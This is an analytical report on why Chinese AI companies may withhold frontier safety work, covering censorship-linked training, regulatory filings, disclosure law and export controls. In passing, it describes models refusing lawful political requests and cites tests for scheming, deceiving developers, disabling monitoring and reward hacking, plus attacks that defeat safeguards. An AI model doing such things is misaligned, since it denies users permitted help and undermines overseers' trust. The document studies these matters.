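# Why Chinese AI companies might keep safety work private

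## What does it mean to say that Chinese safety work is invisible?

The invisible-work hypothesis is that Chinese AI companies do substantial frontier safety work that outsiders do not see, mainly because the companies withhold it. This work addresses the severe risks of the most capable models, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, deception of developers and loss of human control. The leading American companies publish long accounts of how they test for these risks. Chinese companies publish very little, although their models are among the strongest that anyone can download. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether these companies do little of this work or do it and keep the results private.

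### The companies and what they could publish

Seven Chinese companies matter most to the question. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, became widely known abroad with its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Alibaba's Qwen team makes the Qwen models. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly known as Zhipu, makes the GLM models, and Moonshot, also in Beijing, makes Kimi. MiniMax is based in Shanghai. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs the Doubao assistant and a model team named Seed, while Tencent, the owner of WeChat, has a model family named Hunyuan. Many of these companies' models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. *Red Lines* (2026), a study of national security risks from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable open-weight systems. Outsiders can test an open-weight model themselves, but they can't learn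 from it what the company tested before release.

Outsiders learn about a company's own safety work mostly from four kinds of document. A research paper presents a method or a result, often without any tie to a product. A system card is released with a model and describes its tests, limits and safeguards. In a safety framework, a company states which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. An incident report describes something that went wrong and how the company responded. Two or three interested researchers can produce a paper, but management has to commit to a framework, and someone has to finish the system card by launch day.

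The difference between companies is easiest to see in their frameworks. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) counted 12 companies that had published one in 2025. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of safety practices, five have a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and the French company Mistral have none. The three Chinese companies signed a joint pledge on AI safety in December 2024, but its terms are common to all signatories and don't include any company's own thresholds.

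### One word for safety and security

The pledge also raises a translation problem, because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security" and a translator has to choose one. For this reason, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services, has two English titles. Its Chinese drafters translated the key phrase as "basic security requirements", while the translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) preferred "basic safety requirements".

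Most of the standard concerns content security, which means keeping a model's output within Chinese law and political limits. Providers must filter their training data and reject any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". At least 90 percent of a model's sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed types of risk. CSET observed in its introduction to an earlier version from 2024 that some of the risks, such as algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, are familiar everywhere, while the guidelines on questions about China's political system and history are part of Chinese censorship. Content security therefore includes ordinary harm prevention as well as political control.

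Chinese safety testing is partly political. Alex Colville of the China Media Project explains that developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. One of the bodies behind the standard that requires this helped write a set of sample questions, which puts efforts to preserve Uyghur culture under "undermining national unity". Colville's group asked three Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. DeepSeek's R1 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 named none and replied with statements about the government's care for ethnic cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some and also praised official initiatives.

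OpenAI's cyber testing of GPT-5.5 is an example of frontier safety work. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company put the model into 15 simulated network scenarios and recorded, over 16 trials, whether it passed or failed. This is a frontier risk evaluation, a test of whether a model has, or is inclined to use, a capability that could cause severe harm. The Uyghur question tests what a model will say to a user, while OpenAI was testing what its model could do to a computer network. A model that responds well to users might still be able to do a lot of damage to a network.

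Because one word covers both kinds of work, readers can interpret the same Chinese document in opposite ways. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace saw the December 2024 pledge as a surprising agreement with American developers on safeguards against catastrophic risks. Colville objects in his China Media Project article that 10 of the pledge's 17 signatories also worked on the content standard, so "safety and security" in the pledge probably means political security first. The overlap is good evidence that the companies use the word in that sense, but weaker evidence that they use it only in that sense. Chinese institutions do distinguish the two kinds of work when they want to. In February 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published a new version of its safety benchmark. According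 to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, the benchmark has one heading for content safety and a new, separate one for frontier safety, which covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.

The distinction between frontier safety and other work called *anquan* matters for the hypothesis because Chinese law pushes companies much harder on the other work. In mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addressed frontier risks. A company could therefore employ hundreds of people on *anquan* and satisfy every inspector without ever running a frontier risk evaluation. For the same reason, a department's name is weak evidence of what kind of safety work it does. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), published in August, described a new top-level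 unit alongside the Seed team, but the work it listed was sourcing, generating, cleaning and grading data for the company's models. Some of that work may serve frontier safety, but we can't tell how much from the report.

### The gap in the public record

The *AI Safety Index* of July 2026 is the most convenient measure of the gap. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six domains. Most of the evidence came from public documents: system cards, papers, policies, interviews, news reports and outside benchmark results. The institute also sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Five companies replied, and Z.ai was the only Chinese one. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit.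 The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then across domains, to get an overall score on the American scale, where a C counts as 2.0 and an F as 0.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
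| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- |

(The institute printed OpenAI's overall grade as C in its tables and as C+ in its running text, for the same score.)

The three leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, average about 2.3 and the three Chinese companies about 0.7, a difference of roughly a grade and a half. The scores do not divide neatly by nationality, however, since the American company xAI scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and Mistral came last. The invisible-work hypothesis has to explain the gap between the Chinese companies and the three leaders, with Meta some way behind those leaders. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had already found a clear divide between the same three leaders and everyone else. Since then,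 Z.ai has slipped from D to D- and DeepSeek from D to F.

Of the two domains in the table, risk assessment is more relevant here. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers sheets listing what each company had disclosed about each model for five kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, automated AI research, scheming against the developers, and manipulation of people. For DeepSeek's V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max, every entry is "Not Mentioned". Z.ai's GLM-5 has one cyber benchmark score, which the institute judged unrelated to risk assessment, and no details of any dangerous-capability test. An F in this column therefore means that the company disclosed almost nothing about risk assessment, though it may have done more in private.

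The information sharing measure covers more than disclosure. Some of its ten indicators track whether a company publishes technical material, such as the standing instructions it gives its model. Others track whether it takes part in the G7's reporting process, the European Union's code of practice, and the institute's own survey. A Chinese company has less reason than an American one to join some of these schemes, and staying out of them is different from withholding a test result.

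The institute acknowledged that because companies decide what to disclose, it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation. The hypothesis depends on this distinction, so the grades cannot confirm or refute it. The institute also could not check companies' claims and had to assume that official reports were true, so the leading companies' grades may be too high. The Chinese companies' grades may also fail to reflect unpublished work. The institute tried to reduce one source of bias by briefing the reviewers on Chinese regulation, and it suggested that Chinese companies make few voluntary commitments partly because their government expects other things of them.

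The grades also cover only three of the seven Chinese companies, with none for Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance or Tencent, and they stop at 3 June 2026. Headlines from that September and October in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* mention a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, limits on cyber offence in Kimi, and DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task properly.

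### A weak and a strong form

The hypothesis can mean either of two claims, one much stronger than the other. The weaker claim is that some unpublished tests exist. It would be true if even one engineer at Alibaba had run a public set of virology questions on a Qwen model and left the scores in an internal folder.

In its strong form, the claim is that Chinese companies have enough unpublished work to close much of the apparent gap with American companies. This would require programmes on roughly the American scale, which the Future of Life Institute's sheets help illustrate. Anthropic had nine biologists and two chemists test how far its model Claude Opus 4.7 could help with known weapons. It also tested versions from which it had removed the training to refuse harmful requests, since a refusal can hide an ability. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on more than 300 virology questions, on protein and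 DNA design, and on laboratory protocols, where it compared the model with PhD scientists. It also gave outside groups access to look for cyber and deception risks. If the strong form is true, several Chinese companies have specialists, test environments and specially prepared models of this kind, and have left little public trace of them.

Evidence for the weak form isn't enough to establish the strong one. A former employee's memory of one biosecurity test would prove the weak form, but it would be little evidence for the strong form, which depends on how much testing there was, how good it was and how many companies did it. Content security work can't establish the strong form either. A bank of 2,000 questions may be serious work, but it doesn't show whether the model could help someone break into a network.

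### Withheld or merely overlooked

Foreign observers can also miss work that is not secret. A paper may be available only in Chinese, have a title that does not mention safety, or come from an institute that few people abroad follow. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier safety in the six months before May 2024. That count covers the whole country, so it does not measure what the seven companies do, but an observer who reads only system cards would miss these papers. In autumn 2025, AI Safety in China reported that a state-affiliated think tank had released tests of coding models and concluded that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyber attacks. CAICT published a research report on AI safety in November 2025, and an English translation appeared the following year in ChinAI's *CAICT launches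 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

Z.ai's cyber score falls somewhere in between. The company reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2 percent on CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model looks for vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Anthropic used the same benchmark in its cyber risk testing of Claude Opus 4.7, and the Future of Life Institute counted that as part of a safety evaluation. Z.ai presented its score as an achievement, without discussing danger, and got no credit. The score was public, but outsiders can't see whether anyone at Z.ai also treated it as a warning.

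Safety work can be invisible because readers overlook it, which translators and patient readers can remedy, or because somebody decided against publishing it. The usual reasons given for Chinese silence apply only to withheld work. Each is a loss that a company expects from publishing a result, apart from what the result reveals about the quality of its work. A full account of a model's safety training might expose the censorship-related training that accompanies it. Providers must submit their public services to the authorities before launch, and publication might breach the confidentiality of those dealings. A company that announces a dangerous capability in its own model might draw scrutiny from Beijing or foreign governments. Competitors might also use a published test or safeguard without having paid for the research.

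## Would publishing safety work expose censorship-related training?

Chinese companies must build political limits into any model they offer to the public in China, and they do much of this with the same data and tools they use for ordinary harm prevention. A company that fully described its safety training would therefore also describe part of its censorship. This gives it a reason to publish less, though a much stronger one for some kinds of safety work than for others.

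### How content security enters a model

Two official documents describe the process. TC260, China's technical committee for cybersecurity standards, released *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) in February 2024. Its successor, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), is the national standard discussed above. It took effect in November 2025 and has almost the same title in CSET's translation.

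Both documents are based on the same list of 31 risks. Eight come under "core socialist values", which groups subversion, separatism and harm to the national image with terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of personal rights such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate answers and useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

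Companies start with the training data. They sample each source before and after collecting from it, and drop any source above the 5 percent limit for illegal and unhealthy content. They then filter what remains with keyword lists, manual checks and classifiers (models that sort text into categories). The 2024 document also ruled out information that the authorities block under China's cybersecurity laws.

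The keyword list must have at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks under socialist values and at least 100 for each of the nine under discrimination. Companies update it at least once a week, presumably to keep up with new events and slang.

After the first round of training, developers teach the model how to respond to users. Annotators label examples of safe and unsafe answers, a second person reviews every label, and the developers train the model on the reviewed examples. Developers can also use their bank of test questions to improve the model and then test it again, so the same questions may be used for both training and testing.

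Two more question banks test refusals. The model should refuse nearly everything in one and answer nearly everything in the other, which must include questions on China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs". A model that refused every question that mentioned China would therefore fail. The model has to answer these questions while avoiding the 31 risks.

The last layer operates while people are using the service. Companies use keywords and classifiers to screen what users type, and suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden material. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) observed this layer by intercepting the traffic between their browser and five Chinese chatbots. All five blocked some questions before the model began to answer, and blocked some answers while the model was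 writing them or after it had finished. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, the server sent an answer naming Xi Jinping, but the user saw only an error message with a "content security warning".

The main figures in the 2025 standard are as follows.

| What the company prepares or checks | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data | 96% acceptable |
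| Training data, checked by keyword or classifier | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Keyword list | 10,000 keywords | None |
| Questions for testing answers | 2,000, of which at least 1,000 go into a test | 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions to refuse | 500, of which at least 300 go into a test | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500, of which at least 300 go into a test | At most 5% refused |

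Most of these figures are in an appendix of reference methods. The 90 percent pass mark for answers and the 5 percent limit for data sources are in the main text.

### Why one account would reveal the other

The argument for keeping safety work private is that the same list of risks covers both racism and separatism. Companies are supposed to write annotation rules and build classifiers for all 31 risks on it, so annotators may learn to spot racist insults and separatism from the same manual. A company that published the manual would show foreign readers what it tells its staff about Taiwan. It could publish only the pages on racism and violence, but readers would probably ask about the rest.

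Publishing instructions for censorship-related training would embarrass a Chinese company abroad and might lose it business. Everyone may already assume that a Chinese model has political limits, but a foreign customer would find it harder to defend buying one after its maker had published the instructions for imposing them.

In China, a list of forbidden topics is itself politically sensitive. The sample test questions that the China Media Project examined include one set on how human rights advocacy can threaten state power, and another in which academic research or public art can count as terrorism and extremism. A company that released its own test question bank would be publishing hundreds of questions that it has trained its model not to answer. I know of no rule that forbids this outright, but a manager would understandably not want to be the first to try.

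Even a safety score can reveal censorship-related training. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models will assist with organised political manipulation, Chinese models complied less often than most Western ones. This could mean that they were safer or that they avoided politics. To find out, the researchers added 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as the mass detention of Uyghurs. Ten of the 19 models treated these much like any other political topic, with compliance dropping by less than 10 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied with 83 percent of them, compared with 70 percent of benign claims. The researchers attributed part of the two Chinese labs' results to political censorship rather than safety training. A Chinese company that advertised a high refusal rate for manipulation would invite the same check.

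### Which safety work is entangled with censorship

The argument holds for some documents and fails for others. The division below is a judgement based on what each kind of work contains.

| Type of work | Tie to censorship | What publication could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword lists and banks of questions to refuse | Very close | The forbidden topics themselves |
| Refusal training data, behaviour specifications, system prompts | Close | Instructions for political answers, or an obvious gap |
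| Moderation classifiers | Close | A political category and its examples |
| Tests of manipulation and honesty | Partial | Avoidance or false answers on Chinese politics |
| Tests of biological and cyber capabilities | Slight | The existence of a model version without refusals |
| Tests for scheming and loss of control | Slight | Very little |
| Safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks | Slight | Very little |

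A behaviour specification describes how a company wants its model to respond, and a system prompt contains the instructions the model receives before each conversation. Both are hard to publish in part. If a specification covered medical advice, violence and flattery but not politics, any journalist could spot the omission.

A virology test wouldn't expose censorship-related training, because its questions are about viruses and the score would be the same whatever the model had learned about Tiananmen Square. The same is true of tests of whether a model can break into a simulated network, or whether it will disable its own monitoring if given the chance. The official rules don't tie these tests to political content either. In 2024, TC260 advised providers to watch for AI that could deceive humans or replicate itself, and for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.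 But it attached no question bank or pass mark to that advice, and the 2025 standard no longer includes the chapter that contained it.

Safety testing can touch on censorship because testers often use a version of the model without refusal training, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.7. At a Chinese company, such a version might also talk freely about politics, and managers might not want to reveal that it exists. The company could still publish the scores without explaining how it prepared the model, though the results would be less informative.

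Honesty tests could also expose censorship-related training. A model that has learned to give false answers about Chinese history could do badly on a test of whether it deceives its users. A company could limit the test to other subjects, but a careful reader might ask why it left Chinese history out.

### What is already public

Chinese companies and officials have not kept the existence of political training secret. Anyone can read the standards, including the list of 31 risks. The 2025 text names DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax among the organisations that drafted it, and the 2024 text names Zhipu. At least one set of sample questions has been on sale as a companion to the standard.

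The government also publicises the filtering. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, quote the internet regulator's account of its April to July 2025 campaign. The regulator praised 360 and DeepInsight Technology by name for blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content" more accurately. That phrase shows how censorship and safety work can be grouped together. The praise also weakens the claim that Beijing would punish a company simply for admitting that it filters political content.

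Officials are less open about some details. CSET translated a draft of a companion standard on training data, the Standardization Administration of China's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*. China issued the final version in April 2025, but CSET had not seen a full public text of that version when it published its translation.

Alibaba provides the best counterexample among the companies. Its classifier Qwen3Guard sorts both users' prompts and models' answers into safe, controversial and unsafe. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists nine categories of harm:

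- violence, including the making of weapons
- non-violent illegal acts, including hacking
- sexual content
- personal information
- suicide and self-harm
- unethical acts
- politically sensitive topics
- copyright violation
- attempts to override a model's instructions, which apply only to prompts

So a major Chinese company has published a safety document that includes a political category, in the same classifier as weapons and hacking. The Qwen Team also explained how it built the training set of more than 1.19 million examples. It broke its policy into finer topics, had language models write prompts around chosen keywords, and paired dangerous prompts with harmless ones of similar wording. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels. Anyone can download the classifiers and use them commercially.

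The team also used Qwen3Guard to give feedback to another model during training, so anything the classifier treats as political harm can shape how that model behaves. Alibaba published this method even though it involves the entanglement that the argument describes.

The Qwen3Guard report defines "Politically Sensitive Topics" as the deliberate creation or spread of demonstrably false information about governments, historical events or public figures. Few foreign readers would object to that definition, but the classifier seems to go further in practice. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of safety filters for Taiwanese users, examined 21 harmless texts that Qwen3Guard had flagged in its strict setting, which treats controversial material as unsafe. Eighteen were about politics, and many of those were general discussions of public figures. The sample is small and the texts were judged harmless by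 Taiwanese norms, but ordinary political talk clearly falls outside a definition limited to deliberate falsehood.

Alibaba's example suggests that a company can avoid the problem by publishing its methods, categories and test scores, describing the political part in a sentence that sounds like a policy against misinformation, and withholding the sensitive examples. DeepSeek also included safety evaluations in its *Nature* paper on R1. Entanglement with censorship makes full publication awkward, but a company can still publish a good deal.

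### What outsiders can measure

Secrecy is less valuable because researchers can measure censorship-related behaviour by asking the models questions. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five from elsewhere, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. They took the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. When they asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused about 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek's 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10 percent. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8 percent of the time.

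Some of the answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who contributed to nuclear weapons technology. On 30 less sensitive topics, the difference between Chinese and other models was much smaller, so weaker technology was probably not the main cause of the gap on sensitive topics. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison can't establish that regulation caused the refusals.

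A later experiment isolates the political element more cleanly. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They set each request in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the government. Four Chinese models refused 86.1 percent of the English requests set in China, 24.0 percent of those set abroad and 28.5 percent of those set in invented places. Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused the same help for Chinese cities.

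American models showed a much weaker version of the same pattern, refusing 22.9 percent of the requests about China and none of the foreign ones. Sensitivity to China is therefore not unique to models from Chinese developers.

The same researchers had less success when they compared refusals of harmful political and non-political requests. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests. With only eight models, a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.243), and it disappeared when they left out two permissive American models. An overall refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to censorship, and changing one detail in an otherwise identical request works much better.

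Outsiders can also examine the filters around a model. Ablove and colleagues sent each service 80 sensitive queries, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. Of these 240 queries, Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 at least once in five attempts, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. These figures cover only blocking by the service, so a low number doesn't mean that the model answered freely. The traffic also contained internal labels, such as the "Core Socialist Values" tag that Qwen's system put on some conversations.

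Testing a model for censorship is becoming easier. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers tested DeepSeek's R1 on 646 sensitive topics through its programming interface, and some requests returned only the error "Content Exists Risk". In *R1dacted* (2025), one language model wrote 30 questions on each sensitive topic and another judged whether the answers were censored. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) describes a program that searches for refused topics automatically. Staying silent therefore does little to hide a model's censorship, because a graduate student can find it in an afternoon.

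### What secrecy still protects

Measuring a model's behaviour leaves much unknown about what produced it. Outsiders can find that a model refuses to discuss a protest, but they can't recover the full keyword list, its weekly changes or the manual that annotators followed. They also can't tell whether an official asked for a particular change.

Outside researchers also have trouble telling whether censorship is deliberate or a side effect. Liu and colleagues found that the Chinese models refused 42 percent of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone. When asked to classify such requests in Chinese, three of the models correctly recognised 95.2 percent as involving no mobilisation, so they probably didn't refuse because they couldn't see the difference. The companies may have been overcautious about unclear rules, ordinary safety training may have led the models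 to refuse political requests too, or the training data may have been slanted. The researchers couldn't tell which from outside. A company's own records might show the cause, and publishing them would then amount to admitting what outsiders can only suspect.

A leak in 2025 exposed the kind of censorship data that behavioural tests can't supply. In March, TechCrunch reported in *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* that a security researcher had found a dataset of 133,000 examples in an unsecured database on a Baidu server. Its unknown makers had used it with a language model to flag sensitive content about politics, social life and the military. The examples included complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty, and Taiwan came up thousands of times.

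The leak is weak evidence about the seven companies. The server's location doesn't show that Baidu built the dataset, and the dataset was apparently meant for monitoring public opinion rather than training a chatbot to refuse questions. But the leak shows why a company would guard such data, because a foreign reader learns far more about a censor's priorities from thousands of labelled complaints than from a refusal rate.

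### How much of the missing work this explains

Censorship is a good explanation for why Chinese AI companies don't publish refusal datasets, detailed behaviour specifications or complete system prompts. It may also explain why a company would hesitate to release a full system card, since a long chapter on refusals would lead readers to ask about politics. But the company could still publish its biological and cyber results in a separate paper, where readers wouldn't expect a chapter on political answers.

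Fear of exposing censorship also doesn't fit the pattern of what companies leave unpublished. Of the five dangers on the Future of Life Institute's sheets, only manipulation has much to do with political speech. If this fear were the main obstacle, we would expect Chinese companies to be quiet about manipulation and more open about the other four. The institute found nothing on any of the five for DeepSeek's V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. Alibaba had already published a classifier with a political category, and politics is a much more sensitive subject than a virology score.

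The risk of exposing censorship-related training explains only a small part of the missing frontier safety work, perhaps some manipulation and honesty tests and a few details of how testers prepared their models. If Chinese companies hold substantial unpublished results on biological weapons, cyber attacks or loss of control, they must be withholding them for some other reason.

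## Does reporting to regulators keep safety work confidential?

Chinese companies may also stay silent about their safety work because they answer to the government for it instead of the public. Chinese rules might forbid them to publish their tests, or publication might be legal but seem unnecessary to a company that already has its regulator's approval. The evidence for the first explanation is much weaker than for the second.

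### What a company files before launch

The main private channel is the filing a company makes before it launches a public AI service. The legal basis is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them with six other central agencies in July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They don't cover research or internal use, as the law firm Han Kun (2023) pointed out, so a company can train and test a model without filing anything.

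Article 17 of the Measures, which are available in English in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, makes filing compulsory for public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people. In practice this includes general chatbots. The company applies through the CAC's office in its own province and hands over:

- an application form describing the model, its training data and its safeguards
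- a report on the company's own security assessment
- the terms of service for users
- the rules its annotators follow
- its list of blocked keywords
- its bank of test questions

Provincial officials read the file and question the model through an account or interface supplied by the company. If they are satisfied, they send the application to the CAC in Beijing, which does its own review before issuing a filing number. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were asking models from ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot, among others, long lists of questions and reviewing their training data and safety processes. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model needs only a simpler registration with the local office.

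Very little of what companies report to regulators becomes public. The CAC publishes lists that give each service's name, company, province, filing number and date. By the end of 2024 it had listed 302 services. A separate filing for the underlying algorithm includes a short public description of how it works and its purpose. The assessment report, the keywords, the test questions and the officials' findings stay private.

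Outsiders don't see some Chinese safety work, but most of what they miss is content security. Companies base their assessment on the content standard, which sets no tests for frontier risks. A company could volunteer results from such tests and an official could ask for them, but the procedure requires neither. A filing number is therefore almost no evidence that a company has run a frontier risk evaluation, though it is good evidence that the company has a keyword list.

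### Whom the confidentiality clause binds

Article 19 of the Measures allows regulators to inspect a service. The provider must cooperate and explain the source and size of its training data, how annotators labelled it and how the algorithm works. Inspectors "shall keep confidential in accordance with the law" (应当依法予以保密) any state secrets, trade secrets and personal information they learn of in their work. They may not leak this information or pass it unlawfully to others.

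The confidentiality duty in Article 19 applies to the institutions and staff who take part in assessments and inspections. It protects the company and doesn't stop it from publishing its own information. Alibaba, for example, could publish its own security assessment without breaking the article.

A company may hesitate to repeat parts of the exchange, such as the questions officials asked or the changes they demanded. An official might also informally ask a company to keep something quiet, which would leave no public trace. But these reasons apply to the company's dealings with the CAC, not to a biological or cyber test that it ran for its own purposes and never sent to anyone.

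### Software flaws and the Log4j case

Other Chinese rules do restrict what companies can publish. The clearest example is the set of regulations on software vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit) that the CAC and two ministries issued in July 2021. They took effect that September. Cary and Del Rosso describe the main duties in *Sleight of hand* (2023), a study for the Atlantic Council. A company must report a flaw in its products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of finding it. Researchers may not publish details before a patch is available unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. They also may not publish code that shows how to exploit the flaw, or exaggerate how serious it is.

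The rules apply to hardware and software suppliers, network operators, and anyone who looks for flaws or publishes them, according to a summary by the law firm Garrigues. That surely includes AI companies. Other agencies may also see a report after the ministry receives it. Cary and Del Rosso found that the ministry must share its data with the police ministry and the national cyber emergency centre, whose partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security.

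A few months after the rules took effect, Alibaba's cloud business got into trouble with regulators for failing to report a flaw in Log4j. Log4j is a free program that records what other software is doing, and developers had built it into thousands of products. An Alibaba Cloud engineer, Chen Zhaojun, found the flaw and reported it on 24 November 2021 to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j. The industry ministry heard about it from a third party fifteen days later, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*.

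Later that month, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership on cyber threats. Reuters, citing a Chinese business newspaper, wrote that the ministry would reassess the partnership after six months and decide whether to revive it based on the company's internal reforms. Alibaba Cloud said it had not at first realised how severe the flaw was and had not shared the information in time, according to the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

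It isn't clear that Alibaba broke a rule. The flaw was in Apache's software, and Cybersecurity Help's *Chinese authorities suspend deal with Alibaba for failing to report Log4j flaw* relayed the view that the regulations only encourage companies to report flaws in other people's products. Cary and Del Rosso read the regulations more strictly, as also covering products that a company uses. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board wrote in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) that it could find no public official explanation of the penalty. The Chinese government sent the board a statement about Log4j but did not answer its question about sanctions.

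The ministry reportedly objected that Alibaba had not told it about the flaw soon enough. Alibaba's engineer had told Apache in private, as security researchers normally do, and another party made the flaw public before Apache had released a fix to everyone. The reported penalty was the loss of a partnership, with no mention of a fine. A company could reasonably conclude that it should tell the ministry early, but the case gives it little reason to think that it can never publish, even though people sometimes cite the case as proof that Beijing punishes openness.

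The rules may still have reduced publication. The review board worried that they would deter researchers from reporting flaws responsibly. Cary and Del Rosso found that one of China's public vulnerability databases disclosed fewer flaws after the regulations took effect and almost stopped publishing flaws in industrial control systems in 2022. They thought the database was probably waiting for patches.

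For AI companies, the rules matter most when a model finds a real and previously unknown flaw during a cyber test. The company has to handle that flaw like any other, and it can't publish working attack code. It can still publish the model's score and how often the model succeeded. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, Bloomberg) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai carried out security reviews of GLM-5.3 and alerted organisations to flaws in their systems before it released the weights. The public could learn about these reviews without learning how to attack anyone.

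It is less certain whether a weakness in the model itself counts as a vulnerability. The Strategist's *China's vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first* defines the term broadly to cover weaknesses in software, hardware or organisational processes. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards might fit that definition. In at least one case, though, nobody seems to have treated a model's flaw as something to hide. Researchers at Peking University found that a harmless-looking question about paths in a tree could trap DeepSeek's R1 in endless reasoning, and a Chinese cybersecurity site covered the finding. ChinAI noted that CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, then included it in its own safety report.

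### State secrets

China revised its state secrets law in 2024, effective that May. The law covers secrets in defence, diplomacy, the economy, and science and technology, among other fields. The revision also introduced protection for "work secrets", a looser category of information that public bodies produce or obtain in their work and that would do some harm if released.

A safety evaluation could fall under this law if a company ran it on a classified contract, used classified material in it, or found weaknesses in a sensitive government system. The company would then have no choice about publication. But a private company's test of its own commercial model becomes a state secret only if an authority designates it as one, however dangerous the subject. Because the law is broad, a cautious lawyer might still advise against publishing a cyber result, and outsiders would never hear about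 that advice. The law would be a weaker reason to withhold a safety framework, which contains thresholds and promises but no secrets.

### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) counts six AI technologies that would be banned and 17 that would need a licence. Companies must already register any export of the listed technologies, but the bans and licence requirements were still proposals in early December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

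China's export controls come closest of its rules to covering safety methods. The first two columns below follow the summary in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The third is a judgement about which safety work each entry might affect.

| Proposed entry | Treatment | Safety work it might affect |
|---|---|---|
| AI that writes malicious code, alters it to avoid detection and can attack critical systems | Ban | Attack tools and models prepared for cyber tests |
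| AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, above set benchmarks | Licence | Tools for finding and repairing flaws |
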